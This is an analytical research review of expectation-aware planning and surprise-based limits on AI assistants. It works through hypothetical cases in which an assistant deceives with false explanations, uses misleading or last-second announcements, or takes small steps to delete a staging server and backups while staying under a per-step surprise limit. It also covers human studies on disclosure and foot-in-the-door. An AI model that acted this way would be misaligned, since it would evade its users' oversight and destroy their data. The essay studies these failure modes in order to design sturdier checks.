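The balancing method has to solve a new planning problem for every version of the human's model that it considers. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by making explanations part of the plan. Its planner keeps track of the robot's situation, the person's beliefs about that situation, and the facts about the robot's model that the person has learned. Telling the commander that a corridor is clear is then an action with a cost, and its effect is to change the commander's beliefs. The planner can use a physical action only if the robot can perform it and the person believes that the robot can.

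In one example, the planner switches between changing the commander's expectations and changing its own plan as costs change. Most of the robot's actions cost 10. When a message costs 1, the planner sends the commander two messages, one about a clear path and one about a blocked path, and takes its own best route. When a message costs 100, it sends only one and takes a different route through a door. The commander thinks this door is locked, but seeing the robot open it corrects the mistake, so no message about the door is needed. In both cases, the planner had to choose a route that would look optimal to the commander. When Sreedharan and colleagues replaced this requirement with a penalty for routes that don't look optimal, the planner kept the route through the door and sent no messages.

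A rule meant to limit expectation-shaping would miss some of the planner's influence if it covered only messages. As with the door, the planner can also choose a physical action partly because of what the observer will learn from it.

In tests on 75 problems from five standard planning domains, the new method solved 39 within the time limit and a version of the older balancing method solved 22. The results show that one search can handle both options, though the planning models were small and fully specified. As with model reconciliation, the tests measured computation and involved no human observers, so they don't show how people would react to a planner that used these options.

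### What the truth requirement protects

In all the explanations so far, each change to the person's model must bring it closer to the robot's. In their paper on model reconciliation, Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this rule, the planner could deceive the person by giving explanations that contradict its own model. The rest of the method would work as before.

Sreedharan and colleagues show in their book that a planner needs only small changes to mislead someone. One of their methods makes a robot's goal clear to an observer who sees its movements imperfectly. Another hides the goal by keeping several goals plausible. Both use the same underlying search, but with different tests for when to stop and different estimates of which steps look promising. Sreedharan and colleagues present the hiding method as a tool against adversaries, and argue that designers should build systems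 that understand people's mental models without exploiting those models to cause harm.

The truth requirement stops an assistant from instilling a false belief only when the assistant knows the belief is false. The rule compares the explanation with the planner's own model, which may be wrong. Suppose the assistant in the disk-space example gives wiping the staging server a low cost because it doesn't know that developers keep unsaved tests there. The user knows about the tests and gives the wipe a high cost. Model reconciliation can edit action costs, so the procedure replaces the user's figure with the assistant's, and the wipe becomes the lowest-cost plan in both models. The assistant has followed the rule but persuaded the user to give up a correct belief. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for a person who disputes an explanation and corrects the robot's model instead, but that exchange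 is outside the search, which stops once the edited model gives the right plan.

The goals in the person's model of the robot can also be changed. A robot may explain a puzzling plan by revealing a goal that the person didn't know it had, and the plan will then count as fully explained however much the person dislikes the goal. This is because the model covers what the person believes about the robot's abilities, situation and aims, but not what the person wants. A plan is "optimal" in this model if such a robot could be expected to follow it. The method doesn't check whether the person would have allowed the plan.

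### Would people accept a white lie?

Without the truth requirement, the balancing objective would favour lying, because it penalises each fact in an explanation and one false fact may replace several true ones. If a one-fact lie could justify the robot's lowest-cost plan in the table above, that plan would have a value of 1. The robot would then choose it over the balanced plan for any positive α and over the explicable plan for any α above about 0.1. With true explanations, the robot chooses its lowest-cost plan only when α exceeds 0.5.

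Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked people what they thought of this kind of lie. They recruited 147 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had them imagine two teammates searching a building after an earthquake. In this scenario, 49 participants had a human teammate, 50 judged a robot's behaviour towards its human teammate, and 48 had a robot teammate.

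In the white-lie scenario, one teammate asks why the other is taking such a roundabout route. Rubble blocks the direct way in several places, and the route makes sense only if all of them are mentioned. Falsely saying that a certain door is blocked would explain the whole route. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether it was fine to say so. When the teammate was a robot, about 60 per cent approved, but this involved a person lying to a robot, so it isn't evidence that people would accept a robot lying to a person. When participants then learned that the teammate was likely to find out, approval disappeared except among those with a robot teammate.

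Participants were more divided about falsely telling a teammate that an area had already been searched in order to steer the teammate elsewhere. They split into two camps, and it made little difference who was lying to whom or whether the teammate would find out. Across all the scenarios, people judged manipulating a human about the same whether a human or a robot did it, and they were more tolerant of manipulating a robot.

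One question was about an explanation that was accurate but had played no part in choosing the route. Only 15 per cent of participants with a human teammate objected to it, and support was stronger when a robot gave the explanation. The truth requirement would also allow this, since it requires an explanation to be accurate but not to give the planner's actual reason.

The answers are weak evidence about how people would react to a real lie. The scenarios were imaginary, and the statements participants rated already said the lie would make the team or the explanation more effective. No participant had to answer as the person who had been lied to. Still, approval vanished when the lie was likely to be discovered, which suggests that many participants did not expect the teammate to accept it.

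### Using expectations to find a bad objective

A person's expectations can also help a machine find out that it has the wrong objective. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) applies this idea to reward functions, the numerical objectives given to agents. In their account, a person starts with outcomes in mind, imagines how the agent would behave under various rewards, and picks a reward that seems to lead to those outcomes. The reward is misspecified if the agent, acting optimally in the real environment, could violate one of the person's expectations.

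An expectation here is a constraint on how often the agent visits certain states. "Never enter this room" requires the frequency of visits to the room to be zero, and "reach the exit" requires the frequency of visits to the exit to be above zero. Unlike a credence, an expectation in this sense covers what the person wants as well as what they predict.

A simple example has two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. If the supervisor has confused them, any reward that produces the right behaviour in the supervisor's mind will produce the wrong behaviour in reality. Searching for the supervisor's "true" reward therefore doesn't help, so Mechergui and Sreedharan try to recover the expectations behind the reward instead.

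The algorithm uses the reward and the person's model of the agent to infer which states the person might want avoided or visited. If some optimal way of acting in the person's model passes through a state, the person can't have meant to forbid that state, or they would have chosen a different reward. That leaves only the states that no optimal behaviour visits as possibly forbidden. Similarly, a state could be required only if every optimal behaviour visits it. The agent then looks for a way of acting in its own model that avoids all the possibly forbidden states and visits all the possibly required ones. If it can't find one, it asks about the states that cause the conflict, with questions such as "do I need to avoid this?"

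Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world, with a computer giving correct answers in place of a person. The algorithm needed between 1.4 and about 14 questions on average, depending on the problem, and took less than five minutes even on the largest grids. A simplified version of an older method, inverse reward design, asked no questions and violated between about one and six expectations on average. The new algorithm is guaranteed to violate none, but only if its model of the person's beliefs is accurate and the answers are correct, as both were in these tests.

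The agent's questions improve on a surprise score because they concern what the person wants, so the person can forbid something they fully expect to happen. But the agent asks only about states on its lists, and those lists depend on the person's beliefs. The framework takes those beliefs as an input, regardless of where they came from.

Suppose a user asks for more disk space, believing that archiving logs is the best way to get it. No optimal behaviour in the user's model wipes the staging server, so the wiped server goes on the list of states that may be forbidden, and the assistant has to avoid it or ask. Now suppose the assistant first tells the user that a wipe would work just as well, and only then builds its model of the user's beliefs. The wipe is among the optimal behaviours in that model, so the wiped server isn't put on the list and the assistant never asks about it.

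The user chose the objective before hearing the message, when there seemed to be no need to mention the server. Combining that old objective with the user's new beliefs makes it look as though the user had considered the wipe and decided not to forbid it. The algorithm's reasoning would be sound if the user had chosen the objective after hearing the message, since a user who minded the wipe could then have asked the assistant to leave the server alone.

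## When is announcing a drastic action a fair warning, and when does it defeat the test?

The surprise formula rewards an assistant for announcing a wipe whether the user has four days to respond or ten seconds. But users want a warning mainly so that they have time to respond.

### The case for speaking first

Gervasio, Myers and colleagues argue in *Explanation to Avert Surprise* (2018, a workshop paper in CEUR volume 2068) that an agent should explain a surprising action before taking it. They had seen their own autonomous agents suddenly change course and assumed a fault, then learned that there was a good reason, such as a more urgent task. False alarms like these erode trust. In one example, a firefighting drone warns its user that it is diverting to a fire that is growing faster than expected. The warning spares the user a shock and leaves time to change the plan, for instance by sending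 this drone to its original target and another to the new fire.

The agent needs some idea of what will surprise people. Gervasio and colleagues use a list of seven situations that should prompt an explanation, rather than a full model of the user. These include the agent departing from its past behaviour, dropping its plan, acting on information the user lacks, and violating a preference the user has set. In the last case, it should acknowledge the violation and give the reason, as in "Entering no-fly zone to avoid dangerously high winds."

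That message is fine if the supervisor would have made the same choice. Gervasio and colleagues assume a cooperative team with shared objectives, so surprise comes from missing information, which an explanation supplies. Without that assumption, the same message could come from an agent that is overriding its supervisor. The paper also describes messages that let the supervisor confirm or override an action, but its example is an agent with low confidence in its best option. An agent that is confidently wrong about which machines it may delete would have no reason to send such a message.

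The paper's evidence is thin. Four people looked at snapshots of a simulated rescue operation, with and without advance explanations, and all four found the explanations useful. Their task was to understand what the drones were doing, so the study didn't test whether a warning helps anyone stop a bad action.

Gervasio and colleagues recommend explaining a decision before its consequences are apparent. An explanation at that point can prevent surprise but still come too late to stop the action, since a wipe may finish before anyone notices it. Giving a reason may also reduce surprise, even when little time is left to intervene. Foster and Keane (2013) propose that events are more surprising the harder they are to explain, and participants in their experiments rated less familiar outcomes of short stories as more surprising. If they are right, an assistant can make a wipe less surprising by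 adding a plausible reason, even a poor one.

### Five announcements of the same wipe

Whether an announcement is fair depends on when it comes, how specifically it describes the action, how prominent it is, whether it is true, and whether the user can still stop the action. The messages below are invented, and all come before the same wipe.

- A clear question in good time: "The disk will be full by Friday. Archiving old logs would free enough space for a month. Wiping the staging server would free enough for a year, but the tests on it would be lost for good. Should I wipe it? I won't unless you say yes."
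- A last-second notice: "Wiping the staging server in ten seconds to free space."
- A catch-all warning: "I may restructure your files while I work."
- A buried notice, as line 31 of a 40-line plan: "Reinitialise staging volume."
- A list of worse options: "I could delete the backups, drop the production database or wipe the staging server. Wiping the staging server would do the least damage, so I'll do that on Friday."

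| Message | Timing | Specificity | Prominence | Truth | Can the user stop the wipe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear question | Days ahead | Names the server and the loss | High | True | Yes, even by not replying |
| Last-second notice | Seconds ahead | Names the server | High | True | Only if they are watching |
| Catch-all warning | Days ahead | Names no particular action | High | True but vague | Only by stopping all the work |
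| Buried notice | Days ahead | Names the server in jargon | Low | True | Yes, if they find the line |
| List of worse options | Days ahead | Names the server | High | True items, misleading list | Yes, but they don't hear of the logs |

After the clear question, how strongly the user expects the wipe depends on the answer she plans to give. If she minds losing the tests, she will say no, so she gives the wipe a probability close to zero and its surprise score stays high. If she says yes, the score falls because she has agreed to the wipe.

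The last-second notice raises her credence almost to 1, so the surprise score drops to nearly zero. Her forecast is correct, but she can't act on it if she is in a meeting. OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 rejects this kind of announcement in its email clean-up example. In the reply marked as a violation, the assistant says it will do the clean-up and starts at once. The announcement is true, but it leaves the user no time to check which emails the assistant will delete.

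The catch-all warning may raise her credence in the wipe only from 0.002 to 0.01, but that cuts the score from 9 bits to 6.6, which is under the 7-bit limit used earlier. Under the penalty form with k = 1, the wipe needs a credence of about 0.028 to beat archiving in silence, so the assistant would still archive the logs. The warning lowers the score much more if the system describes strategies loosely, because the user then fully expects "restructuring files", and a wipe can count as an instance of it. She has no specific action to refuse, so she must either accept the vague warning or turn down the whole job.

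Experiments on persuasion suggest that specific warnings can work better than general ones. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It shifted their views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale when they saw no notice and by 13.1 when a prominent label identified it as an AI. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the stance it would argue for and the order to hide its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points. The plain label added little new information, since 98 to 99 per cent of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI. The fuller notice combined several pieces of information, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

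A more specific warning doesn't always help, though. In a small test described in Daylian Cain's dissertation on disclosure, 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a suggested figure that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Some read that the figure came from someone who wanted an artificially high answer, and others read that the source "may have been trying" to influence them. Neither warning had a significant effect, and the students' answers still shifted towards the suggested figures.

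The buried notice makes users expect the wipe only if they read line 31 and understand it. Users who skim the plan expect the wipe no more than before, whatever the expectation model records, so they don't know they have a reason to object during the days they have to do so.

People may not fully take in even a conspicuous warning. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked people to choose an e-book with the help of a chatbot that promoted a fifth of the catalogue. Without a warning, 61.2 per cent chose a promoted book. With an upfront warning and "Sponsored" labels, 55.5 per cent did, but the difference was not significant. Afterwards, Salvi and colleagues told participants which books had been promoted and let them reconsider whether to keep their book or take a dollar. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points,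 as much among those who had been warned as among those who hadn't. This may be because the first group had not fully taken in the earlier warning.

The list of worse options raises the user's credence in the wipe by leaving out archiving. If she takes the list as complete and thinks the assistant will probably choose the mildest item, she might give the wipe a probability of 0.8, which is a surprise score of 0.3 bits. She can say no and has time to do so, but she thinks the alternatives are worse and may even thank the assistant for its restraint.

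### "I expect him to be late"

Someone waiting for a friend at a restaurant can expect him to be late, meaning she predicts it, and still expect him to be on time, meaning she demands it. If he texts that he will be forty minutes late, she becomes nearly certain of it and can order without him. The text is useful, but she hasn't agreed to the delay, and sending such a text every week wouldn't make his lateness acceptable.

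The surprise score depends only on what the user predicts. Before the assistant says anything, her prediction partly reflects her wishes, because she expects a good assistant to avoid what she would mind. After the announcement, she can predict the wipe from the assistant's words whether or not she wants it, so the test compares the plan with a prediction based on that same plan.

A real question restores the connection between prediction and approval. If the assistant will wipe the server only after a yes, then to predict the wipe the user has to predict her own answer. This suggests a simple measure, which no published source seems to state in this form, of how much her wishes still matter after a message m:

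influence = P(action | m, user wants it) − P(action | m, user does not want it)

The influence is close to 1 for the clear question, because the assistant wipes the server if the user wants it to and leaves it alone if she doesn't. Suppose only one user in ten is at the keyboard in time to react to the last-second notice. The wipe then goes ahead with probability 1 if the user wants it and 0.9 if she doesn't, so the influence is 0.1. If one unwilling user in five finds a buried notice, the influence is 0.2. The surprise score can be close to zero in all three cases.

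A high value doesn't guarantee a fair warning. The list of worse options could score close to 1, since the assistant may well stop when asked, but the list misleads the user about what she should want. A fair warning therefore has to be truthful and complete enough for the user to form her own view, and it has to leave her able to act on that view.

People can also find it hard to refuse even when they know what is going on. In six experiments on advice, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The burden of disclosure*, found that telling people about an adviser's conflict of interest could lower their trust in the advice yet increase the pressure to follow it, if they felt obliged to satisfy the adviser's interests. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, add that people comply less when they can decline quietly or have an excuse for saying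 no. Users may feel less of this pressure with software, but an assistant could create some by describing how much work it has already put into a plan.

### Disclosure as a licence

Experiments on human advisers show that having to give a warning can make them less careful. The advisers disclosed a motive, not an action, so the experiments are only a loose parallel to an assistant that announces a wipe.

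In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore concluded that advisers may give more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. Cain's dissertation describes the experiment, in which 147 Carnegie Mellon students were advisers or estimators over six rounds. In each round, the estimators guessed the value of a jar of coins they had seen for about ten seconds from three feet away. The advisers had examined the jar closely, knew it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one of the groups where advisers were paid for high guesses, estimators saw a note in large bold type below the advice explaining how the adviser was paid.

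| Average per jar or round | Paid for accuracy, disclosed | Paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

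Advisers with a conflict of interest inflated their advice by about $3.30 above their private estimates when the estimator didn't know about the conflict, and by about $7.10 when the estimator did. Estimators who were warned made guesses about $2.50 further from the advice, but the advice was $4 higher. Their errors were significantly larger, and their pay was lower, though the difference in pay narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052).

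Cain and colleagues propose two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate to compensate because they expect a warned listener to discount their advice (strategic exaggeration). They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned (moral licensing).

The coin jars are imperfect evidence because the students generally underestimated them, so inflated advice sometimes pushed a guess towards the truth. The average guess after disclosure was almost exactly the jars' true average of $18.16, but errors were larger because the guesses were more widely scattered. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, studied the two mechanisms further. Sunita Sah later repeated their main study, in which advisers suggested house prices to people with less information. Disclosure again led advisers to give more biased advice. It had little or no effect on the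 recipients' estimates, but when Sah pooled the original results with the replication, recipients were financially worse off with disclosure.

Other experiments found that disclosure reduced bias, and researchers disagree about why. In another set of studies, Sah found that disclosure tended to increase bias when people playing advisers saw self-interest as the norm, as in financial advice, and to reduce it when they saw putting the client first as the norm. Cain and Banker object that in several of the favourable experiments, including some of Sah's, advisers gave advice they knew to be wrong, which made their dishonesty unrealistically clear. They argue that disclosure works less well when bias is unintentional or an adviser can plausibly deny it. Cain is defending his own earlier findings, but the distinction is useful for assistants too, because a user can easily check whether the server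 has gone but not whether wiping it was necessary.

The strongest evidence that disclosure can help comes from experiments in which advisers could avoid the conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, asked people to estimate the number of filled dots in a large grid with an adviser's help. When advisers had to accept payment for high guesses, their advice averaged 29 dots too high without disclosure and 92 too high with it. In a second experiment, advisers could choose to be paid for accuracy instead. The conflict was accepted by 63 per cent of advisers when they wouldn't have to disclose it and 33 per cent when they would. Their advice averaged 62 dots too high without disclosure and 8 too high with it. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) argues that policy should move from revealing conflicts of interest to resolving them.

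Advisers in the second dot experiment had a reason to avoid the conflict of interest, because disclosing it could make them look bad. An assistant would be making a comparable choice if it dropped the wipe because it would have to announce it. The surprise formula creates the opposite incentive, because announcing the wipe lowers the penalty for it. An assistant doesn't need to feel guilt or relief for this to happen. The studies of human advisers can't show whether trained assistants behave this way, but they show that giving a warning can weaken a person's restraint.

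### Penalising announcements can teach silence

A designer might respond by penalising any message that makes a drastic action seem more likely. In the disk-space example, let V be the value of the wipe and c the penalty for announcing it. With k = 1 and a credence of one half after the announcement, the options score as follows:

- archive the logs in silence: 4.85
- announce the wipe and carry it out: V − 1 − c
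- wipe the server in silence: about V − 9

At the original value of 10, a penalty above about 4.2 makes the assistant go back to archiving logs. If V is instead 20, perhaps because the assistant has found malware on the server, it will wipe the server whatever the penalty is. It warns the user first if c is below about 8 and gives no warning if c is higher.

Raising the penalty to 8 also raises the value at which the assistant starts to wipe the server, from about 5.8 to 13.8. Raising the penalty further only removes warnings and prevents no more wipes, because above 13.8 the assistant does better by wiping silently than by archiving. If the rule counted any mention of the wipe that raised the user's credence, it would also discourage the clear question, which is the message most worth encouraging.

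People can create a similar incentive by punishing those who are open with them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used the same chatbot throughout their experiment, but participants who read its instructions found the methods of the campaign behind it less acceptable, and supported stronger penalties, than those who saw only the AI label. A campaign that cared only about its reputation would have learned to hide its instructions. In *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, Sah and Feiler (2020) ask whether an adviser who discloses a bonus loses trust even after giving it up to recommend the better product.

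A chatbot can also hide its influence effectively by staying silent about it. When Salvi and colleagues told their chatbot to conceal its promotion of certain books, participants' accuracy in identifying those books fell from 17.9 to 9.5 per cent. The chatbot became less persuasive, but 40.7 per cent of participants still chose a promoted book, compared with 22.4 per cent of those who used an ordinary search page.

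Staying silent is less attractive when the other person will be told about it. In a third experiment, Sah and Loewenstein let some advisers decide whether to disclose how they were paid, but told the recipients if an adviser chose not to. Only 23 per cent of these advisers accepted the conflict of interest, close to the 16 per cent who did so under compulsory disclosure and well below the 39 per cent with no disclosure. Similarly, an assistant's designer could have the system, instead of the assistant, report every drastic action taken without warning. The designer could then penalise the assistant for acting before the user has had a chance to answer, but not for giving a warning.

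## Can small steps make a drastic action seem normal?

An assistant can change what its user expects without announcing anything, because people predict its behaviour partly from what it has already done. An expectation model that updates after every action will track these changes, so each action helps to set the surprise score of the next.

### Four steps of 3 bits

Suppose the disk in the earlier example keeps filling up, and the assistant frees space every week under a hard limit of 3 bits per action. It could delete a scratch folder, drop a test database, wipe the staging server or delete the backups. At first, the user thinks there is a 1 in 8 chance that the assistant will ever go as far as the scratch folder, and that each further step is one-eighth as likely as the one before. These numbers are also invented, but the staging server's 1 in 512 is close to the 0.002 used earlier. The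 table shows how each step's surprise score, in bits, changes as the weeks go by.

| | Scratch folder | Test database | Staging server | Backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| After the scratch folder | done | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| After the test database | done | done | 3 | 6 |
| After the staging server | done | done | done | 3 |

In the first week, the limit allows the assistant to delete only the scratch folder. The user sees that the folder is gone and doesn't object. The probability she gives the next step rises to 1 in 8, so a week later the assistant may drop the test database. In the fourth week it deletes the backups. The user originally gave this a probability of 1 in 4,096, or 12 bits of surprise, but no single step measured more than 3 bits.

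The example works only if the user sees the four steps as points on one scale, so that an assistant willing to take any of them would already have taken the milder ones. When she sees a step she thought had a 1 in 8 chance, she can rule out seven-eighths of the possibilities. None of those included the more drastic steps, so her credence in each of those steps correctly rises eightfold. Her silence also matters, because an objection would lower her credence in the next step if she expected the assistant to respect the objection.

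If she instead treats the scratch folder as a one-off with no bearing on databases, the test database stays at 6 bits and the limit stops the assistant after one step. The limit also holds if the first deletion only doubles her credence in the next step, since the database then scores 5 bits. But the assistant may still get within the limit by deleting more scratch folders. If each deletion doubled her credence that the test database would be next, three would bring it down to 3 bits.

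The assistant can do this without a long-term plan. A short training horizon hinders influence whose benefit comes late, but here each step can bring an immediate benefit. If each step frees more space than the last, an assistant that looks only a week ahead and picks the most valuable permitted action will end up deleting the backups.

### Do people accept what creeps up on them?

The example is about what the user predicts. Several experiments have tested whether people also become more willing to accept an action when it is reached in small steps, and the results are weaker than the popular idea of a slippery slope suggests.

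*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reports the experiments that fit best, but Bazerman no longer stands by them. Participants looked at pictures of a jar of pennies and approved or rejected someone else's estimate of the money in it. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 per cent of the truth. Approval earned them 4 per cent of the estimate. They were checked at random one time in ten, and lost $5 if they had approved an estimate outside that range.

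The jars always held about $10. Half of the 76 participants in the first study saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a jump to $14. The other half saw the estimates rise by about 40 cents a round to the same $14. Over the last six rounds, when everyone saw the same inflated estimates, the gradual group approved 52 per cent of them and the abrupt group 24 per cent. Wanting the money can't fully explain the difference, because a similar gap appeared in a later study in which 65 participants were paid for judging the estimates correctly. In that study, the gradual group approved 19 per cent of the inflated estimates and the abrupt group 3 per cent.

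Another of the studies tested what participants believed by paying them for accurate estimates of their own after twelve rounds. The gradual group guessed $11.14 on average and the abrupt group $10.23, so the gradual group's idea of what a jar normally holds had apparently risen, though it was still well below $14.

In February 2025, Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report on the data behind their joint papers, that he had helped run a direct replication of a representative study and it did not confirm the original result. He had "lost faith in the paper's claims". According to the site, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had the raw data. The penny-jar task is a clear way to test for gradual normalisation, but these results aren't good evidence that it happens.

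Research on financial reporting does not support the idea either. In *Why financial executives do bad things*, auditors judging executives' decisions did not react to whether misconduct had built up from minor indiscretions, although they saw a higher risk of fraud when the chief financial officer set a bad tone. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* reports four experiments on people's own conduct, in which participants were more likely to commit severe corruption when they got the chance straight away than when they had first engaged in minor forms of it.

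The evidence is better for a related effect called foot-in-the-door, in which agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. In the best-known experiment, which Freedman and Fraser published in 1966, researchers asked people to display a big safe-driving sign. According to a post on the community site of Macmillan Learning, a textbook publisher, 76 per cent of those who had earlier been asked to display a small safe-driving sign agreed to the big one, compared with fewer than 20 per cent of a control group. When the earlier request was on another subject or was to sign a petition, 47 per cent agreed. The 76 per cent includes people who had refused the small sign, so the experiment doesn't show that agreeing to the first request is what matters.

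Later studies found much smaller effects. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon's *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984) combined earlier experiments and found a correlation of 0.17 between the first request and later compliance, even under the best conditions. If half the participants agreed to the large request overall, that would mean roughly 58 per cent agreed after a small request and 42 per cent without one. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues' *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (2024) found an effect of 0.44 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.29 to 0.59) in foot-in-the-door studies that asked for help, donations or other good deeds. The 1984 correlation is equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations.

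The effect also varies from place to place. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports that a direct replication of the original study worked in Ukraine in 2003 but not in Poland, and that no later study has matched the size of Freedman and Fraser's effect.

An assistant working its way up to deleting backups is a different case from these experiments, because the user tolerates the steps instead of carrying them out, and the steps aren't charitable. Dillard and colleagues found that foot-in-the-door needs a prosocial topic to work at all. Ferguson and colleagues combined 132 results from experiments in which people first did, recalled or imagined something bad, and found no reliable tendency for this to lead to more bad behaviour. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* did not find the stronger effect that one theory predicts when the first request takes more effort.

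So small steps probably don't do much to change what people will accept. They could still be used to game the surprise-avoidance criterion, because its score depends on what people expect, and expectations can shift while standards stay the same.

### Getting used to an agent's quirks

Expectations also change for good reasons. In *Explicability?*, a survey of the terms planning researchers use for understandable behaviour, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) suspect that agents may have less need to act as people expect once people are used to the agents' "quirks". They note that the research they surveyed dealt only with one-off interactions.

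The Fetch robot tucks in its arm before moving. A new user finds this odd, but after a week of watching she expects it and has a more accurate picture of the robot. A surprise-avoidance criterion should then stop penalizing the tuck.

Unlike in normalisation, the robot's behaviour stays the same while the user learns to predict it. The robot tucks its arm on the first day for the same reason as on the hundredth. In the disk-space example, the assistant's behaviour changes whenever the user's forecast does, and it deletes the backups only because its earlier deletions have brought the score down to 3 bits. To tell the two cases apart, one can ask whether the agent would have done the same thing on the first day if the criterion had allowed it only what the user expected then.

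The two cases also produce different patterns of scores. Suppose the user starts out thinking there is a 1 in 8 chance that the robot always tucks its arm and a 7 in 8 chance that it never does. The first tuck scores 3 bits and every later one scores zero. Each of the four deletions scores 3 bits. A long run of scores just under the limit is a reason to look more closely, because a user who is getting to know a stable agent should be less and less surprised.

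People can come to expect a robot's habit and still not want it. Chakraborti and colleagues discuss a household robot that doesn't vacuum while elderly residents are asleep, and remark that it might make no difference to the algorithm whether this reflects the residents' preferences or their expectations. That may be true over a single night, but the difference would matter after a month of vacuuming at three in the morning, because the residents would expect the noise and still want to sleep.

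The four steps also have a legitimate version. A manager who sees that a new employee handles small jobs well will often hand over bigger ones, and a user may do the same with an assistant. The user then decides to extend the assistant's authority, whereas in the disk-space example the assistant extends its own and takes the user's silence as evidence that she expected it.

### Counting the whole distance

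A designer could respond by adding up the surprise scores and stopping the assistant when the total exceeds a limit. This works in the disk-space example because small steps divide the surprise without reducing the total. The probability of reaching the backups is the product of the four steps' probabilities. Multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding bits, so the four scores of 3 add up to the original 12. With a limit of 7 bits, the assistant could delete the scratch folder and drop the test database but would have to leave the staging server alone.

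Another remedy is to score each action twice, once against the user's current expectations and once against those she had at the start. The action on the staging server scores 3 bits against her current expectations and 9 against her original ones, so a limit of 7 bits on the second score also protects the server.

The table compares the remedies on four invented patterns of behaviour. In the second, the assistant reaches the backups in twelve smaller steps, each with a credence of 0.5. In the last, it takes eighty routine actions, each with a credence of 0.9 no matter how long it has been working.

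| Pattern | Highest current reading | Last action against the start | Running total | Total with 1 free bit per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps to the backups | 3 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Twelve steps to the backups | 1 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| A thousand arm tucks | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Eighty routine actions | 0.15 | 0.15 | 12.2 | 0 |

The running total works well for the robot. The first tuck adds 3 bits and later ones add nothing, so a quirk counts only while it is new. But the total also grows during ordinary work, since even an action with a credence of 0.9 adds 0.15 bits. A busy assistant would use up a 7-bit budget in 46 such actions without doing anything odd.

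Ignoring the first bit of surprise in every action, the obvious fix, keeps eighty routine actions from counting against the budget, but it also exempts the twelve small steps to the backups. Resetting the budget at intervals has a similar flaw. If it resets every Monday, an assistant that takes one step a week never uses more than 3 bits of it.

Measuring surprise against the user's original expectations separates the four patterns correctly, however many steps the assistant takes. But it ignores what the user learns along the way. Under the penalty form of the criterion, the robot would be penalized for 3 bits of surprise on each of its thousand trips, long after the user had stopped noticing the tuck. The designer also has to keep the original expectation model.

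Both remedies depend on how the system describes an action. An assistant that deletes one small folder a day may eventually empty a server, but "delete a small folder" scores the same 3 bits every day when measured against what the user expected at the start. A running total also stays low, because the user soon expects the daily deletion and the new scores fall towards zero. To catch the gradual deletion, the system has to score the accumulated result, here an empty server, as well as the latest action.

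A sensible compromise is to keep measuring against the starting point but let the user move it. She could approve the arm tuck once, and it would stop counting. She shouldn't have to approve one small step at a time, though, because the foot-in-the-door experiments suggest that each yes may make the next a little more likely. A better request would describe the whole change from the starting point: "Last month I only archived logs. Since then I have deleted a scratch folder and a test database. May I wipe the staging server?"

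## Do trained AI systems learn to influence the people who judge them?

The examples so far have used invented numbers to show that an assistant can gain by shaping what its user expects. Whether real systems would do this depends on whether their training rewards influencing the people who judge them, and on whether they are good at it. There is strong evidence that current systems can influence people, but the evidence that ordinary training teaches them to do so is mixed. Nobody seems to have documented a system using influence to get an action past a test of surprise.

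### Four axes of manipulation

Influence ranges from honest advice to fraud, and researchers disagree about where manipulation begins. Carroll and colleagues describe four factors that a definition of manipulation can include: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

An incentive to influence people is neither sufficient nor necessary for a system to be manipulative. A language model without one can still pick up manipulative habits from the human writing it learns to imitate. Intent is harder to establish because nobody can directly observe a language model's goals or beliefs, and one test that Carroll and colleagues review depends on both. It counts an action as intended if the system had alternatives and the action did at least as well as any of them, judged by the system's own goals and beliefs about the world.

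Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Researchers can ask people whether they noticed the influence, but the question itself may prompt them to say yes. Harm depends on a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. If the person is instead compared with how they were at the start, every significant change looks harmful, even learning something true from the news.

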